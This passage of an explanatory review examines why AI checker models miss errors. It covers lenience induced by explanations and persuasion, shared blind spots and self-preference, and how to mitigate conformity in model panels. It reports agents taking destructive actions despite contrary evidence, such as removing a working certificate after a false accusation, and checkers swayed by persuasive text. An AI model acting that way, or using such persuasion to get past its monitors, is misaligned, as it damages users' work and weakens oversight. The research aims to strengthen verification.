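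That comparison matters because a checker may lean towards accepting whatever it reads, so a high rate of accepted errors does not by itself show that the worker's argument persuaded it. Some leaning is sensible. If the worker is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 that any given output is correct before the checker reads it. A checker that cannot assess the question would make the fewest mistakes by accepting everything, but it would add nothing to the worker's judgement.

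### What a plain explanation does

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models check answers to questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. Six of the checkers were proprietary, and eight were open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was the worker and answered 180 questions, 96 of them wrongly. Each checker saw the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key. It rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the first two ratings counted as rejection.

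The checkers also judged the same answers with one of three kinds of explanation attached. For the first, GPT-5.4 mini was given the answer and told to explain in 80 to 100 words why it was correct. For a chart of national incomes, it wrote that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's just above it, so Ethiopia has the second-lowest income. The second was the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with its answer. For the third, the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement.

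The checkers rejected 42.4 per cent of the wrong answers on average when the answers came without an explanation. They rejected 29.7 per cent when given a plain explanation, 28.6 per cent when given the original reasoning, and 29.9 per cent when given deliberate persuasion. Persuasion therefore did no better than an ordinary justification. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique had added, and the ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect. When the writer could see the image, threats lowered rejection by 15.2 percentage points and densely packed information by 14.4.

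When wrong answers came with an explanation, a checker accepted 36 to 39 per cent of those it had previously called definitely incorrect. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, since a checker does not always give the same verdict twice. Checkers accepted 10 per cent of the same answers when they instead read a filler text that mentioned "key visual elements" but nothing specific to the question, which gives an idea of how many.

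Extra text alone does not make checkers lenient, since the filler made them slightly stricter on average. An explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter, rejecting 74.5 per cent of the wrong answers and 54.0 per cent of the right ones. The checkers were evidently responding to the text's claims about the answer they were checking.

### Criterion and discriminability

Plain explanations also reduced the rejection of right answers, from 23.3 to 12.6 per cent. The checkers might have become more lenient, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or both. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities.

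The theory assumes that the checker forms an impression of how correct each output looks, and that these impressions fall on a single scale. Right outputs look more correct on average, but the impressions of right and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The checker rejects everything below some threshold. *Discriminability*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is 0 if the checker cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is 0 for a neutral checker, positive for a strict one and negative for a lenient one.

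We can calculate both from the two rejection rates, because each rate is the share of one curve that lies below the threshold. The function *z* turns such a share into a position on the curve. For example, *z* is 0 for 50 per cent, about −1 for 16 per cent and about +1 for 84 per cent. Then

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

c = ½ [z(share of wrong outputs rejected) + z(share of right outputs rejected)].

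| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% (z = −0.19) | 29.7% (z = −0.53) |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% (z = −0.73) | 12.6% (z = −1.15) |
| Discriminability, d′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Criterion, c | −0.46 | −0.84 |

Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each checker and averaged them. The criterion fell by 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50), and discriminability rose by 0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26). The explanations thus made the checkers more lenient towards both correct and incorrect answers. Discriminability started at only about 0.5, so its confidence interval is too wide to rule out a moderate change.

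Becoming more lenient was a mistake under these conditions. The checkers were already lenient, although more than half of the answers were wrong. Every answer came with an explanation, so having one was no sign that an answer was right. The content of the explanations could still have helped if those for wrong answers had contained visible flaws, but then discriminability would have clearly risen, and it did not. In a working system, a checker might have more reason to trust a good explanation if workers found wrong answers harder to explain than right ones, which GPT-5.4 mini apparently did not.

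### What this means for a hundred outputs

Most workers are right more often than GPT-5.4 mini was on these questions. The table applies the average rejection rates to 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong.

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Right outputs accepted | 61.4 | 69.9 |
| Right outputs rejected | 18.6 | 10.1 |
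| Correct verdicts in total | 69.8 | 75.9 |

The checker accepts about 14 of the 20 errors when explanations accompany the outputs, compared with 11 or 12 when they do not. Yet the number of correct verdicts rises from 70 to 76, because right outputs are far more common than errors and the checker rejects fewer of them when it sees explanations. A checker that accepted everything would give 80 correct verdicts and catch no errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had improved the checker. In Cai and colleagues' set, where right and wrong answers were almost equally common, accuracy fell by less than two points and so reflected little of the loss in error detection.

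Whether the leniency does more harm than good depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In this example, the checker lets through 2.5 more errors when it sees explanations, but makes 8.6 fewer wrongful rejections. Explanations are therefore harmful overall if a missed error does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, which is plausible for a medical report and less so for a list of suggested headlines. The calculation assumes that the rejection rates would stay the same with a different mix of outputs, which the experiment did not test.

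### Checkers that could answer the question themselves

When asked the 180 questions directly, the models answered only 52 per cent correctly on average, so many of them knew too little to challenge the worker's account. Cai and colleagues also used 70 easy questions, which the models answered correctly 93 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 mini invented a wrong answer to each and wrote persuasive arguments for it. These easy questions are the study's closest equivalent to an Asch trial, because the checkers could usually have answered them correctly alone.

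The checkers rejected 84 per cent of these wrong answers when they came without an argument and 77 per cent when they came with one. This effect was roughly half as large as on the main questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, yet it accepted about 14 per cent of the wrong answers without an argument and 20 per cent with one. A model may be able to answer a question but not use that ability when it only has to give a verdict. The proprietary models were also running at their lowest reasoning setting, which would make this more likely.

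Cai and colleagues asked six open-weight checkers to reason before giving their verdict, which reduced the effect but did not remove it. Explanations raised the average rating of a wrong answer by 14.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 11.5 points when the checkers reasoned first. Soffer and colleagues found a much larger improvement with unanimous peers, where reasoning halved the effect. The rise was 22.7 points when the explanation and the answer formed a single text. Workers usually write that way, so the main experiment, which kept the two apart, may understate the problem.

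Two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend. Gemini rejected 61.5 per cent of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 67.7 per cent when they came with a plain one. Luna rejected 28.1 and 38.5 per cent. Gemini's resistance is more convincing because it became slightly stricter by the same amount whether it read an explanation or the filler, so the content of the explanations seems not to have influenced it. Without explanations, Luna barely distinguished right from wrong answers, rejecting 22.6 per cent of the right ones and 28.1 per cent of the wrong ones. Its ability to tell them apart improved with explanations, but also with filler.

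On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday photographs, Luna's rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0 to 70.8 per cent when it read plain explanations, and Gemini's fell from 92.5 to 90.8 per cent. The open-weight models' rates fell by 20 percentage points on average. More capable models therefore seem to resist better, but a model that answers questions well can still be swayed. Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the main questions correctly than any other model, yet explanations lowered its rejection of wrong answers on them from 40.6 to 33.0 per cent.

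### Does an assertive tone matter by itself?

The plain explanations in that study were matter-of-fact, so their effect did not depend on an assertive tone. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested tone separately. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, the summaries were paraphrases of each other written by one model, so neither should have been preferred. The researchers then rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts.

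Rewriting a summary in an assertive style moved 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards it, depending on the model. Padding a summary with redundant sentences had an effect of the same size. The shift towards assertive summaries rose to between 8 and 14 per cent when the prompt told the models to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. It fell to 2 per cent or less when they first had to write notes with supporting quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone. A list of criteria can apparently give a model more chances to reward a confident style, whereas having to quote the text ties the score to evidence that tone does not change.

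Tone also affected the reasons the models gave. By the study's measure of similarity in wording, about half to two thirds of their explanations echoed the assertive style, for instance by treating certainty as a merit. A checker's written reasons are therefore a poor guide to whether tone influenced its verdict.

These results probably apply more to close calls than to clear errors. Two paraphrases differ in little except style, so a small cue can decide between them, but a checker that has noticed a false statement may ignore how firmly the worker made it. The models also had to choose between two texts instead of accepting or rejecting one, and Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their experiment and the finding that rhetoric added nothing to a plain explanation together suggest that a worker's reasons matter more than its tone.

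### Accepting almost everything

A checker can also be lenient in general, without being persuaded by a particular argument. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty high-school-level Python programs. Each model then checked the feedback from all 14. The checkers recognised more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy looked high because most of the feedback was valid.

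Under the formulas above, rejecting 25 per cent of invalid feedback and 4 per cent of valid feedback gives a discriminability of about 1.1 and a criterion of about −1.2. These checkers were better at telling valid feedback from invalid than those in Cai and colleagues' study, but also much more lenient. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 per cent, and accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8 per cent. Its discriminability is also about 1.1, with a criterion of −0.4. It seems to have been stricter than the group but no better at telling the two apart, though the comparison is rough because the group figures are rounded limits.

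A majority vote does not correct a bias that most checkers share. The Singapore team used the checkers' verdicts to estimate how good each model's feedback was. A majority vote among the 14 checkers reduced the largest error in these estimates only from 17.6 to 14.8 per cent. Treating feedback as invalid whenever at least four checkers objected reduced it to 2.8 per cent, because the stricter rule offset the checkers' leniency.

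The study had no condition that removed the persuasive content from the feedback, so it cannot show whether the checkers deferred to the authors, could not see the faults, or were simply inclined to say yes.

### Deference and shared blindness

A checker that defers could have found the worker's error but gives more weight to the worker's output than to its own assessment. A checker with *shared blindness* would have made the same error itself, so the output looks right to it. In the opening example, a checker defers if it would have answered 59 when asked directly but accepts 57 after reading the worker's explanation. It has shared blindness if it would have answered 57 when asked directly.

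Deference and shared blindness lead the checker to the same verdict but need different remedies. Hiding the worker's explanation, or having the checker answer before it reads the worker's output, could prevent deference. Neither would fix shared blindness, which requires a different model or new evidence, such as the result of dividing 57 by 3. A researcher can tell the two apart by asking the checker the original question without showing it the worker's answer. Cai and colleagues' results on easy questions are mostly evidence of deference, because the checkers usually gave the right answer when asked directly.

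*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found strong signs that a checker shares the worker's blind spots. The study tested six open-weight models, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, on five collections of questions about medical images. In a fresh context, the models accepted about seven in ten of their own wrong answers. They saw each answer without any argument for it, so a worker's reasoning could not have persuaded them.

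To find out whether the models accepted all errors readily or especially their own, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models check the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. They analysed the 122,364 verdicts with a statistical model that adjusted for how readily each checker accepted answers and how believable each model's errors were. After this adjustment, a checker's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A checker that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept between 70 and 90 per cent of its own.

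Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these ratios do not show why the models favoured their own errors. A model might also prefer phrasing it recognises as its own. They therefore ran a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, checkers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. Jin and colleagues take the difference of 7.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) as a sign that a general preference for their own writing cannot be the whole explanation for the models' behaviour.

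The test is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems. Gemma-4-E4B accounts for much of the difference, with 26 points, while the other five models range from −7 to +14. A checker may also prefer its own right answers without favouring them as its own. If it silently answers the question again and compares the results, it will tend to accept whatever it would have answered itself, right or wrong.

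The clearest evidence comes from asking the models the same questions again without showing them their earlier wrong answers. Of the new answers, 79.0 per cent repeated the old error or were compatible with it, and by a separate scoring only 8.3 per cent were right. We would expect this from copies that work from the same context. Deference cannot explain it, because the context contained nothing to defer to.

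Jin and colleagues then tried to give the checker evidence that it had not used before. The procedure applies to answers that the checker has accepted, and all its steps use the same model:

1. An instance answers the question without seeing the worker's answer.
2. Another turns the disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as which side a mark is on.
3. A third looks at the image and answers only that question, without seeing either of the two answers.
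4. A fourth decides which answer the observation supports, without knowing which one came from the worker.

Averaged over the five collections, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 73 to 40 per cent, but acceptance of right answers also fell, from 84 to 62 per cent. In signal-detection terms, the criterion rose from about −0.8 to 0 and discriminability from about 0.4 to 0.6. The checkers accepted fewer errors mostly because they became stricter, though they also became somewhat better at telling right from wrong. The medical questions were unusually hard for these models. In a smaller comparison, models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points fewer of their own errors on general images, so the rates in this study are probably not typical.

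### Choosing a different model as the checker

If a checker misses errors because it shares the worker's blind spots, a checker from another family should catch more of them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open-weight models check their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The nine problem sets ranged from Sudoku and mathematics to science and common knowledge, and the checkers reasoned before giving a verdict.

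Lu and colleagues measure a checker's usefulness by its *gain*:

gain = share of accepted outputs that are right − share of all outputs that are right.

This is the improvement a developer could expect from having the worker retry until the checker accepts. In the example of 100 outputs, 84.2 per cent of the accepted outputs are right without explanations, a gain of 4.2 points. With plain explanations, the gain is 3.3 points. The difference is small because the lenient checker also accepts more right outputs.

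Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Checkers also accepted more errors from workers whose solutions resembled their own, even when the workers came from a different family.

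Lu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards solutions that resemble their own reasoning. The same pattern would appear if checkers missed the errors they would make themselves, since models that write similar solutions probably make similar mistakes. Problem difficulty may also explain part of the pattern. A strong model fails mainly on hard problems, so nearly all the errors it has to catch in its own work are on hard problems, while those from other families include weaker models' errors on easy problems. Jin and colleagues' design is less open to this objection because every checker judged the same set of errors and the analysis accounted for which model made each error.

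Strong reasoning models may also gain little from checking their own solutions because they already check while solving, so a second check repeats work that failed the first time. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73 per cent of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2 per cent of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

Checkers brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact. A checker can confirm a finished Sudoku grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes, which takes much less work than filling it in. Confirming a fact about chemistry usually requires knowing the fact, so a checker that lacks the knowledge has no independent way to test the worker's claim.

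### Workers that give up correct work

The checker's verdict often goes back to the worker, and a mistaken verdict can then lead the worker to keep a wrong answer or change a right one. In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own feedback. Depending on the collection, 67 to 96 per cent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval, and at most 6 per cent had become right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 per cent.

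A worker can also defer to a false accusation. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, using 365 tasks. In each task, an agent (a model that can use tools and change files) had finished a job correctly or taken over correct work, and then a message or project document blamed that work for a later problem. The agent had records that supported the work, but it could not access the systems containing the facts that would have disproved the accusation. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

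In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault and asks the agent to fix the problem. The agent found that no replacement certificate was available and noted that removing the current one would disable secure connections, but it removed the certificate anyway. To measure the harm, Mao and colleagues replayed 60 connections to the site that had worked before the removal, and all 60 failed.

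Mao and colleagues tested 14 models. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60 per cent of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make the harmful change, while stronger ones often made the change even after finding the evidence that supported the original work. Agents damaged work they had just completed more often than earlier work that came with saved records. Accusations were especially risky when they came from people in authority or appeared in the project's own instructions. The same model also behaved differently depending on the software that gave it its tools.

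Every accusation in these tasks was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have scored perfectly. The experiment measures how often agents abandon correct work, but not how well they tell a false complaint from a justified one. The accusations also came from sources such as colleagues and project files, and a worker might treat a checker's rejection differently.

Even so, the result matters for how strict a checker should be. In the example of 100 outputs, the stricter checker, which reads no explanations, catches 2.5 more errors than the lenient one but also sends back 8.6 more right outputs. Even if the worker repairs every real error sent back, the stricter checker leaves more wrong outputs in the end when the worker spoils more than about 30 per cent of the right outputs it gets back. MiniMax-M2.7 spoiled right outputs at twice that rate when falsely accused of an error.

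## What protects a correct answer without blocking correction?

An instance that ignored its peers would never adopt their errors, but it would never accept their corrections either. A remedy for conformity therefore has to reduce harmful revision without losing too many beneficial revisions. How many is too many depends on how often the instance starts out right. If it is right with probability *p*, and a remedy lowers its harmful revision rate by *h* and its beneficial revision rate by *b*, its accuracy changes by

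p·h − (1 − p)·b.

If an instance starts out right 80 per cent of the time, a remedy can reduce beneficial revision by up to four points for each point of harmful revision it prevents without lowering accuracy. Many experiments on remedies use peers who are always wrong, so they measure harmful revision (*h*) but not beneficial revision (*b*).

### Keeping the first vote

A panel's simplest remedy is to ignore the discussion and keep the first vote. Li and colleagues tested this by replaying 6,525 saved debates and returning the initial majority's answer. This prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, which lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Keeping the first vote would be worthwhile only if a collapse did more than 3.2 times as much harm as a missed correction.

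Most of these changes came from weak models with many errors to correct. The balance between corrections and collapses is different for a panel that starts out mostly right. In the GLM-4.6 panel described earlier, keeping the first vote would have prevented six collapses but also five corrections.

A more selective rule might keep the first vote only when a collapse seems likely. Li and colleagues trained one such rule to predict collapses from how readily a model changed its answers in separate tests. When they tuned the rule for overall benefit and applied it to models that were not in its training data, it never intervened. A simpler rule returned to the first vote whenever the majority changed in the first round of discussion. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, this rule prevented 74 collapses and blocked 56 corrections, a net gain of 1.4 percentage points. All 74 prevented collapses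 were in four groups of debates that were especially prone to collapse. In the other groups, the rule blocked seven corrections.

### Prompting the instances most likely to yield

A developer could also keep the discussion and encourage only the most suggestible instances to think independently. Hao and colleagues tried this with their copies of GPT-4o, and the result depended on whether they used the answer key to choose which copies to encourage.

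The version that used the answer key included only correct answers that had not changed when the copy reconsidered alone. These answers were ranked by risk, and the copies that gave the riskiest fifth were prompted to judge independently. Harmful revision in this group fell by 13.6 points, and accuracy rose by 14.6.

A working system has no answer key, so the other version ranked all 5,200 answers by how likely the copy was to adopt a peer's answer, whether right or wrong. Among the 1,040 answers in the top fifth, the prompt prevented about 15 harmful revisions and 22 beneficial ones. It also prevented about 57 switches between wrong answers, which do not affect accuracy. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points within the top fifth (95 per cent confidence interval −3.5 to +2.0) and by −0.15 points across all 5,200 answers. Neither change could be distinguished from zero.

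The ranking failed because it predicted which copies would change their answers, but not which changes would be harmful. Hao and colleagues predicted adoption of a peer's answer with a score of 0.80, but harmful adoption with a score of only 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that a practical remedy needs some independent sign of which answer is correct.

### Reasoning before answering

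Asking a model to reason before it answers cut conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. Qu and colleagues got less encouraging results with the same method. They also tested a prompt that asked the model to reflect on the conversation after it had read its peers' responses and answered again. The table averages their results over panels with and without an authority label.

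| | No intervention | Reasoning before each answer | Reflecting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful revision, six wrong peers | 63.9% | 36.5% | 41.2% |
| Beneficial revision, six correct peers | 52.7% | 32.5% | 33.4% |

When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, reasoning cut harmful revision by 43 per cent in Qu and colleagues' experiment, nearly as much as the fall in conformity that Soffer and colleagues found. But Soffer and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, so they could not detect a loss of beneficial revision.

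The designs also differ in what the model's context contained. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the model's first answer and the reasoning behind it stayed in the context, so a model that had reasoned its way to a wrong answer could repeat the argument. When six peers gave the correct answer, the share of initially wrong models that kept their original answer rose from 27.4 to 50.3 per cent. Soffer and colleagues' models reasoned in a fresh context that contained no earlier answer. Reasoning may block fewer corrections without one, but neither study tested this.

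According to Qu and colleagues' figures, reasoning protects about 27 of every 100 right answers that face six wrong peers, and blocks about 20 corrections for every 100 wrong answers that face six right peers. Whether this helps on balance depends on how often each situation arises. If seven copies are each right 80 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, then under Bay and Yearick's model of varying difficulty a wrong copy faces six right ones 2.9 times as often as a right copy faces six wrong ones. Reasoning would then block about two corrections for every right answer it protected. Reasoning also makes first answers more accurate, an important benefit that this calculation leaves out.

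Reflecting afterwards was slightly more selective than it appears in the table. It led models to return to their first answer after 41 per cent of the harmful revisions caused by six wrong peers and 28 per cent of the beneficial revisions prompted by six correct ones. But it still blocked nearly as many corrections as reasoning did and protected fewer right answers.

### Adding a correct dissenter

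In Asch's experiments, an ally who gave the correct answer removed most of the group's influence. Kumarappan and Mujoo found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B when they replaced one of three wrong peers with a correct one. The table shows how often the model yielded for each position of the peers' text in its context.

| Where the peers' text appeared | Three wrong peers | Two wrong, one correct without reasons | Two wrong, one correct with an argument |
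|---|---|---|---|
| A user message | 75.8% | 13.3% | 5.3% |
| The model's own earlier turns | 97.8% | 34.8% | 24.5% |
| The result of a software tool | 97.8% | 55.3% | 44.3% |

Yielding fell by 54 to 73 points when the dissenter gave an argument. Soffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that a correct dissenter among seven peers without group labels didn't help on average. Conformity was 13.3 per cent without a dissenter and 14.1 per cent with one. With a dissenter, all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, conformity fell sharply only as the correct peers approached a majority.

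A dissenter that gave no reasons still provided 80 to 90 per cent of the protection, as the middle column of the table shows. The two studies' results therefore cannot differ mainly because Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter argued for its answer while Soffer and colleagues' dissenter gave only a letter. Bad reasons could be worse than none. When the dissenter gave a deliberately weak argument in the model's own earlier turns, the model yielded on 44.3 per cent of questions, compared with 34.8 per cent when the dissenter gave no argument.

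The size of the majority does not explain the difference either, at least when the peers' text is in a user message, as in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. With the text there, one dissenter among six peers reduced Llama's yielding from 78 to 20 per cent. Size mattered more when the text was in the model's own turns, where one dissenter reduced yielding only from 97 to 74 per cent.

Three other differences may explain more:

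- **The statement of agreement.** Kumarappan and Mujoo's unanimous prompt ended by saying that all three models agreed, which would be false with a dissenter present. When they removed such a sentence from a prompt with unnamed peers, yielding fell from 81.0 to 35.8 per cent, although every peer was still wrong. Some of the dissenter's apparent effect may therefore come from the loss of this sentence.
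- **The announcement of dissent.** The dissenter without reasons wrote that it disagreed with the other models. Soffer and colleagues' dissenter supplied one letter in the middle of a list, which a model could easily overlook.
- **The starting rate.** Llama yielded on most questions when the peers were unanimous, so its rate had much further to fall than the 13.3 per cent average in Soffer and colleagues' experiment.

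The size of Kumarappan and Mujoo's effect also depends on their measure, which is based on the model's internal state after the opening words of an answer. When they omitted those words and recalibrated the measure, one dissenter among four peers reduced yielding from 68 to 36 per cent, a drop about half as large as the original one.

Group labels can make a correct dissenter increase a model's conformity to a wrong majority. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct dissenter from the other group raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. When the majority belonged to the other group, a correct dissenter from the model's own group lowered it from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent. Safety credentials had a larger effect. When the prompt described both the model and the wrong majority as having a credential, a correct dissenter without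 one raised conformity from 23.5 to 35.8 per cent. Having the model reason before answering removed the average harm from a dissenter in the other group, but Soffer and colleagues did not test whether it also did so for credentials. Developers can avoid the problem by hiding labels that carry no information about accuracy or shared errors.

A developer who could reliably add a correct dissenter would already know the answer. An instance told to oppose the majority would give a wrong answer whenever the majority was right, and neither study measured how many right answers would be lost this way. It is safer to preserve the disagreements that arise when instances answer independently. This helps against deference, but copies with the same context often do not disagree, so it does little against errors they share. A model from another family is more likely to disagree in those cases.

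### Telling instances how sycophantic their peers are

If a peer tends to agree with whatever it reads, its agreement with a majority adds little evidence. A developer could measure this tendency and include a score for each peer in the prompt, so that an instance can give less weight to the more suggestible peers.

Models respond to descriptions of this kind. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, a peer's track record affected how likely an instance was to adopt that peer's answer. Soffer and colleagues' models, which were told nothing about their own standing, followed a wrong majority in 19.6 per cent of trials when its members had a safety credential and in 6.2 per cent when they did not. But these results do not show that models can use a sycophancy score well. Every majority in the credential test was wrong, so any label that reduced trust would have seemed to help.

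A sycophancy score measures how easily a peer yields, not how often it is right. A highly sycophantic peer can still give a good answer before it reads anyone else's. An instance that discounted everything from this peer would lose useful evidence, including corrections. The score should therefore affect only the weight of answers the peer gave after reading others. Showing only the peers' first answers would avoid much of the problem without a score, but it would hide any corrections they made later. Neither approach can reveal an error that all the peers made independently.

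### Telling a checker to be cautious

A checker reads one worker's output instead of a panel's answers, so the remaining remedies change its instructions or what it reads. The easiest is to add a warning to the prompt. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested five warnings on Llama-3.1-8B with three peers who gave wrong answers. Because this was a panel setting, the results are only indirect evidence about checkers. The best warning, which told the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said and to verify them with its own reasoning, reduced yielding from 75.8 to 10.8 per cent. Telling the model to trust its initial judgement reduced it only to 56.5 per cent.

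The best warning worked less well against claims it did not describe. When the prompt stated a wrong answer as correct without mentioning peers, the warning reduced yielding only from 64.0 to 50.3 per cent. A worker's output usually takes this form, presenting an answer without citing other models.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also report that the warning had almost no effect without the forced opening words. This may be weak evidence about the warning, because without those words their uncalibrated measure gave 43 to 49 per cent in all 16 of their main conditions, including those with very different kinds of pressure.

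In tests on actual checkers, Cai and colleagues found that common remedies, including a caution prompt, gave only limited protection, which varied between models. A warning takes no information away from the checker, but it can make the checker discount sound explanations along with misleading ones. Kumarappan and Mujoo's test could not detect this problem, because every claim was false and the model could answer every question on its own. A warning may reduce deference, but it cannot help a checker notice an error that the checker would also make.

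### Recording the checker's answer first

Soffer and colleagues recommend that instances commit to an answer before they see any peers' output. A checker would therefore solve the problem and record its answer before reading the worker's output. The worker cannot influence the recorded answer, and the checker can look more closely where the two disagree. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment also yielded less when they had written down an answer first.

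Cai and colleagues tested having the checker solve the question first, and found that this too gave limited or inconsistent protection. Its value depends on how well the checker can answer. Suppose a checker accepts an output only if it matches the checker's own answer. On the main questions, the models answered correctly 52 per cent of the time on average when asked directly, so this rule would reject about 48 per cent of correct outputs. The same models rejected 23 per cent of correct outputs when they simply judged answers without explanations. On the easy questions, which they answered correctly 93 per cent of the time, the rule would reject only about 7 per cent.

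The rule also fails when the worker and the checker are copies that tend to make the same mistakes. When the models in Jin and colleagues' study retried questions they had gotten wrong, they usually repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. A checker that accepted every such match would do no better than one that judged the output directly.

A more flexible checker can investigate a mismatch instead of immediately rejecting the output. This preserves all the information in the worker's output but requires solving the problem twice. The checker may still defend its own mistake, as Qu and colleagues' models did when they could still see their earlier reasoning. Another instance could compare the answers using the checker's recorded answer without its reasoning, which could reduce this risk but would also hide flaws in that reasoning.

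### Withholding the worker's explanation

Hiding an explanation from a checker prevents the checker from deferring to it. But without explanations, Cai and colleagues' checkers were on average stricter towards both right and wrong answers, and not clearly better at telling them apart.

The average hides differences between models. The table shows each checker's discriminability, *d′*, calculated from Cai and colleagues' rejection rates.

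| Checker | With plain explanation | Explanation withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Without explanations, Gemini 3 Flash and InternVL3.5-8B were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while Gemma 3-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna were worse. Each checker judged only 180 answers per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A developer would need to test the remedy on the checker they plan to use, with both right and wrong answers.

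Withholding the explanation also hides useful information. A worker may point to the relevant line of a document, or write out a step that contains a visible mistake. In the prime-number example, the explanation shows that the worker never tried dividing by 3. As a compromise, the checker could record a verdict before seeing the explanation, then read the explanation and change the verdict only if it can confirm a specific point. This would limit deference while keeping the worker's evidence available. Neither withholding the explanation nor delaying it helps with shared blindness, because a checker that would make the same error still accepts the wrong answer.

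### Demanding evidence that can be run or looked up

Warnings and withheld explanations mostly change how strict a checker is. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct answers, the checker needs evidence that differs between right and wrong answers. For the prime-number question, it can run a program that divides 57 by 3. For a claim about a document, it can find the relevant passage in the document. Qu and colleagues also recommend checking peers' answers against the task before combining them.

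Suppose 20 of a worker's 100 outputs are wrong, and a test gives the correct verdict 95 per cent of the time for right and wrong outputs alike. A checker that follows the test accepts one wrong output and rejects four right ones. At the average rates in Cai and colleagues' study, a checker that reads no explanation accepts 11 or 12 wrong outputs and rejects about 19 right ones. The test reduces both kinds of error because it makes the checker better at telling right outputs from wrong ones (discriminability), not just more or less willing to accept them (criterion).

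External evidence can counter deference by giving the checker a reason to reject a confident worker's answer. It can also expose an error that both instances share, provided that the test does not depend on the same mistaken belief. Jin and colleagues' procedure only partly met this condition, because the same model that made the error also inspected the image.

The test must also cover the relevant error. A program that checked only whether 57 was divisible by 2, 5, 7 and 11 would run correctly and approve the wrong answer. This kind of omission is likely if the worker, or a copy with the same blind spot, writes the test. The faulty test in Vaid's experiment instead failed all correct code, so a checker that treated the test's result as final would have rejected every honest solution.

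The software around the checker should run the test itself and not accept the worker's report of a result. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, Llama nearly always yielded to arguments presented as a tool's output, even when they were deliberately weak (99.8 per cent of questions). That output consisted of other models' opinions, and the tool had not tested the answer. A developer who lets a worker write text where tool output appears would make deference worse.

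Some outputs have no decisive test. A checker can run code or look up a quotation, but it may have no comparable way to settle a forecast or a judgement of quality. Rejecting every output that can't be tested this way would block many correct ones. The checker can instead mark these claims as unverified and pass them to a person or a different model, along with both its own answer and the worker's.
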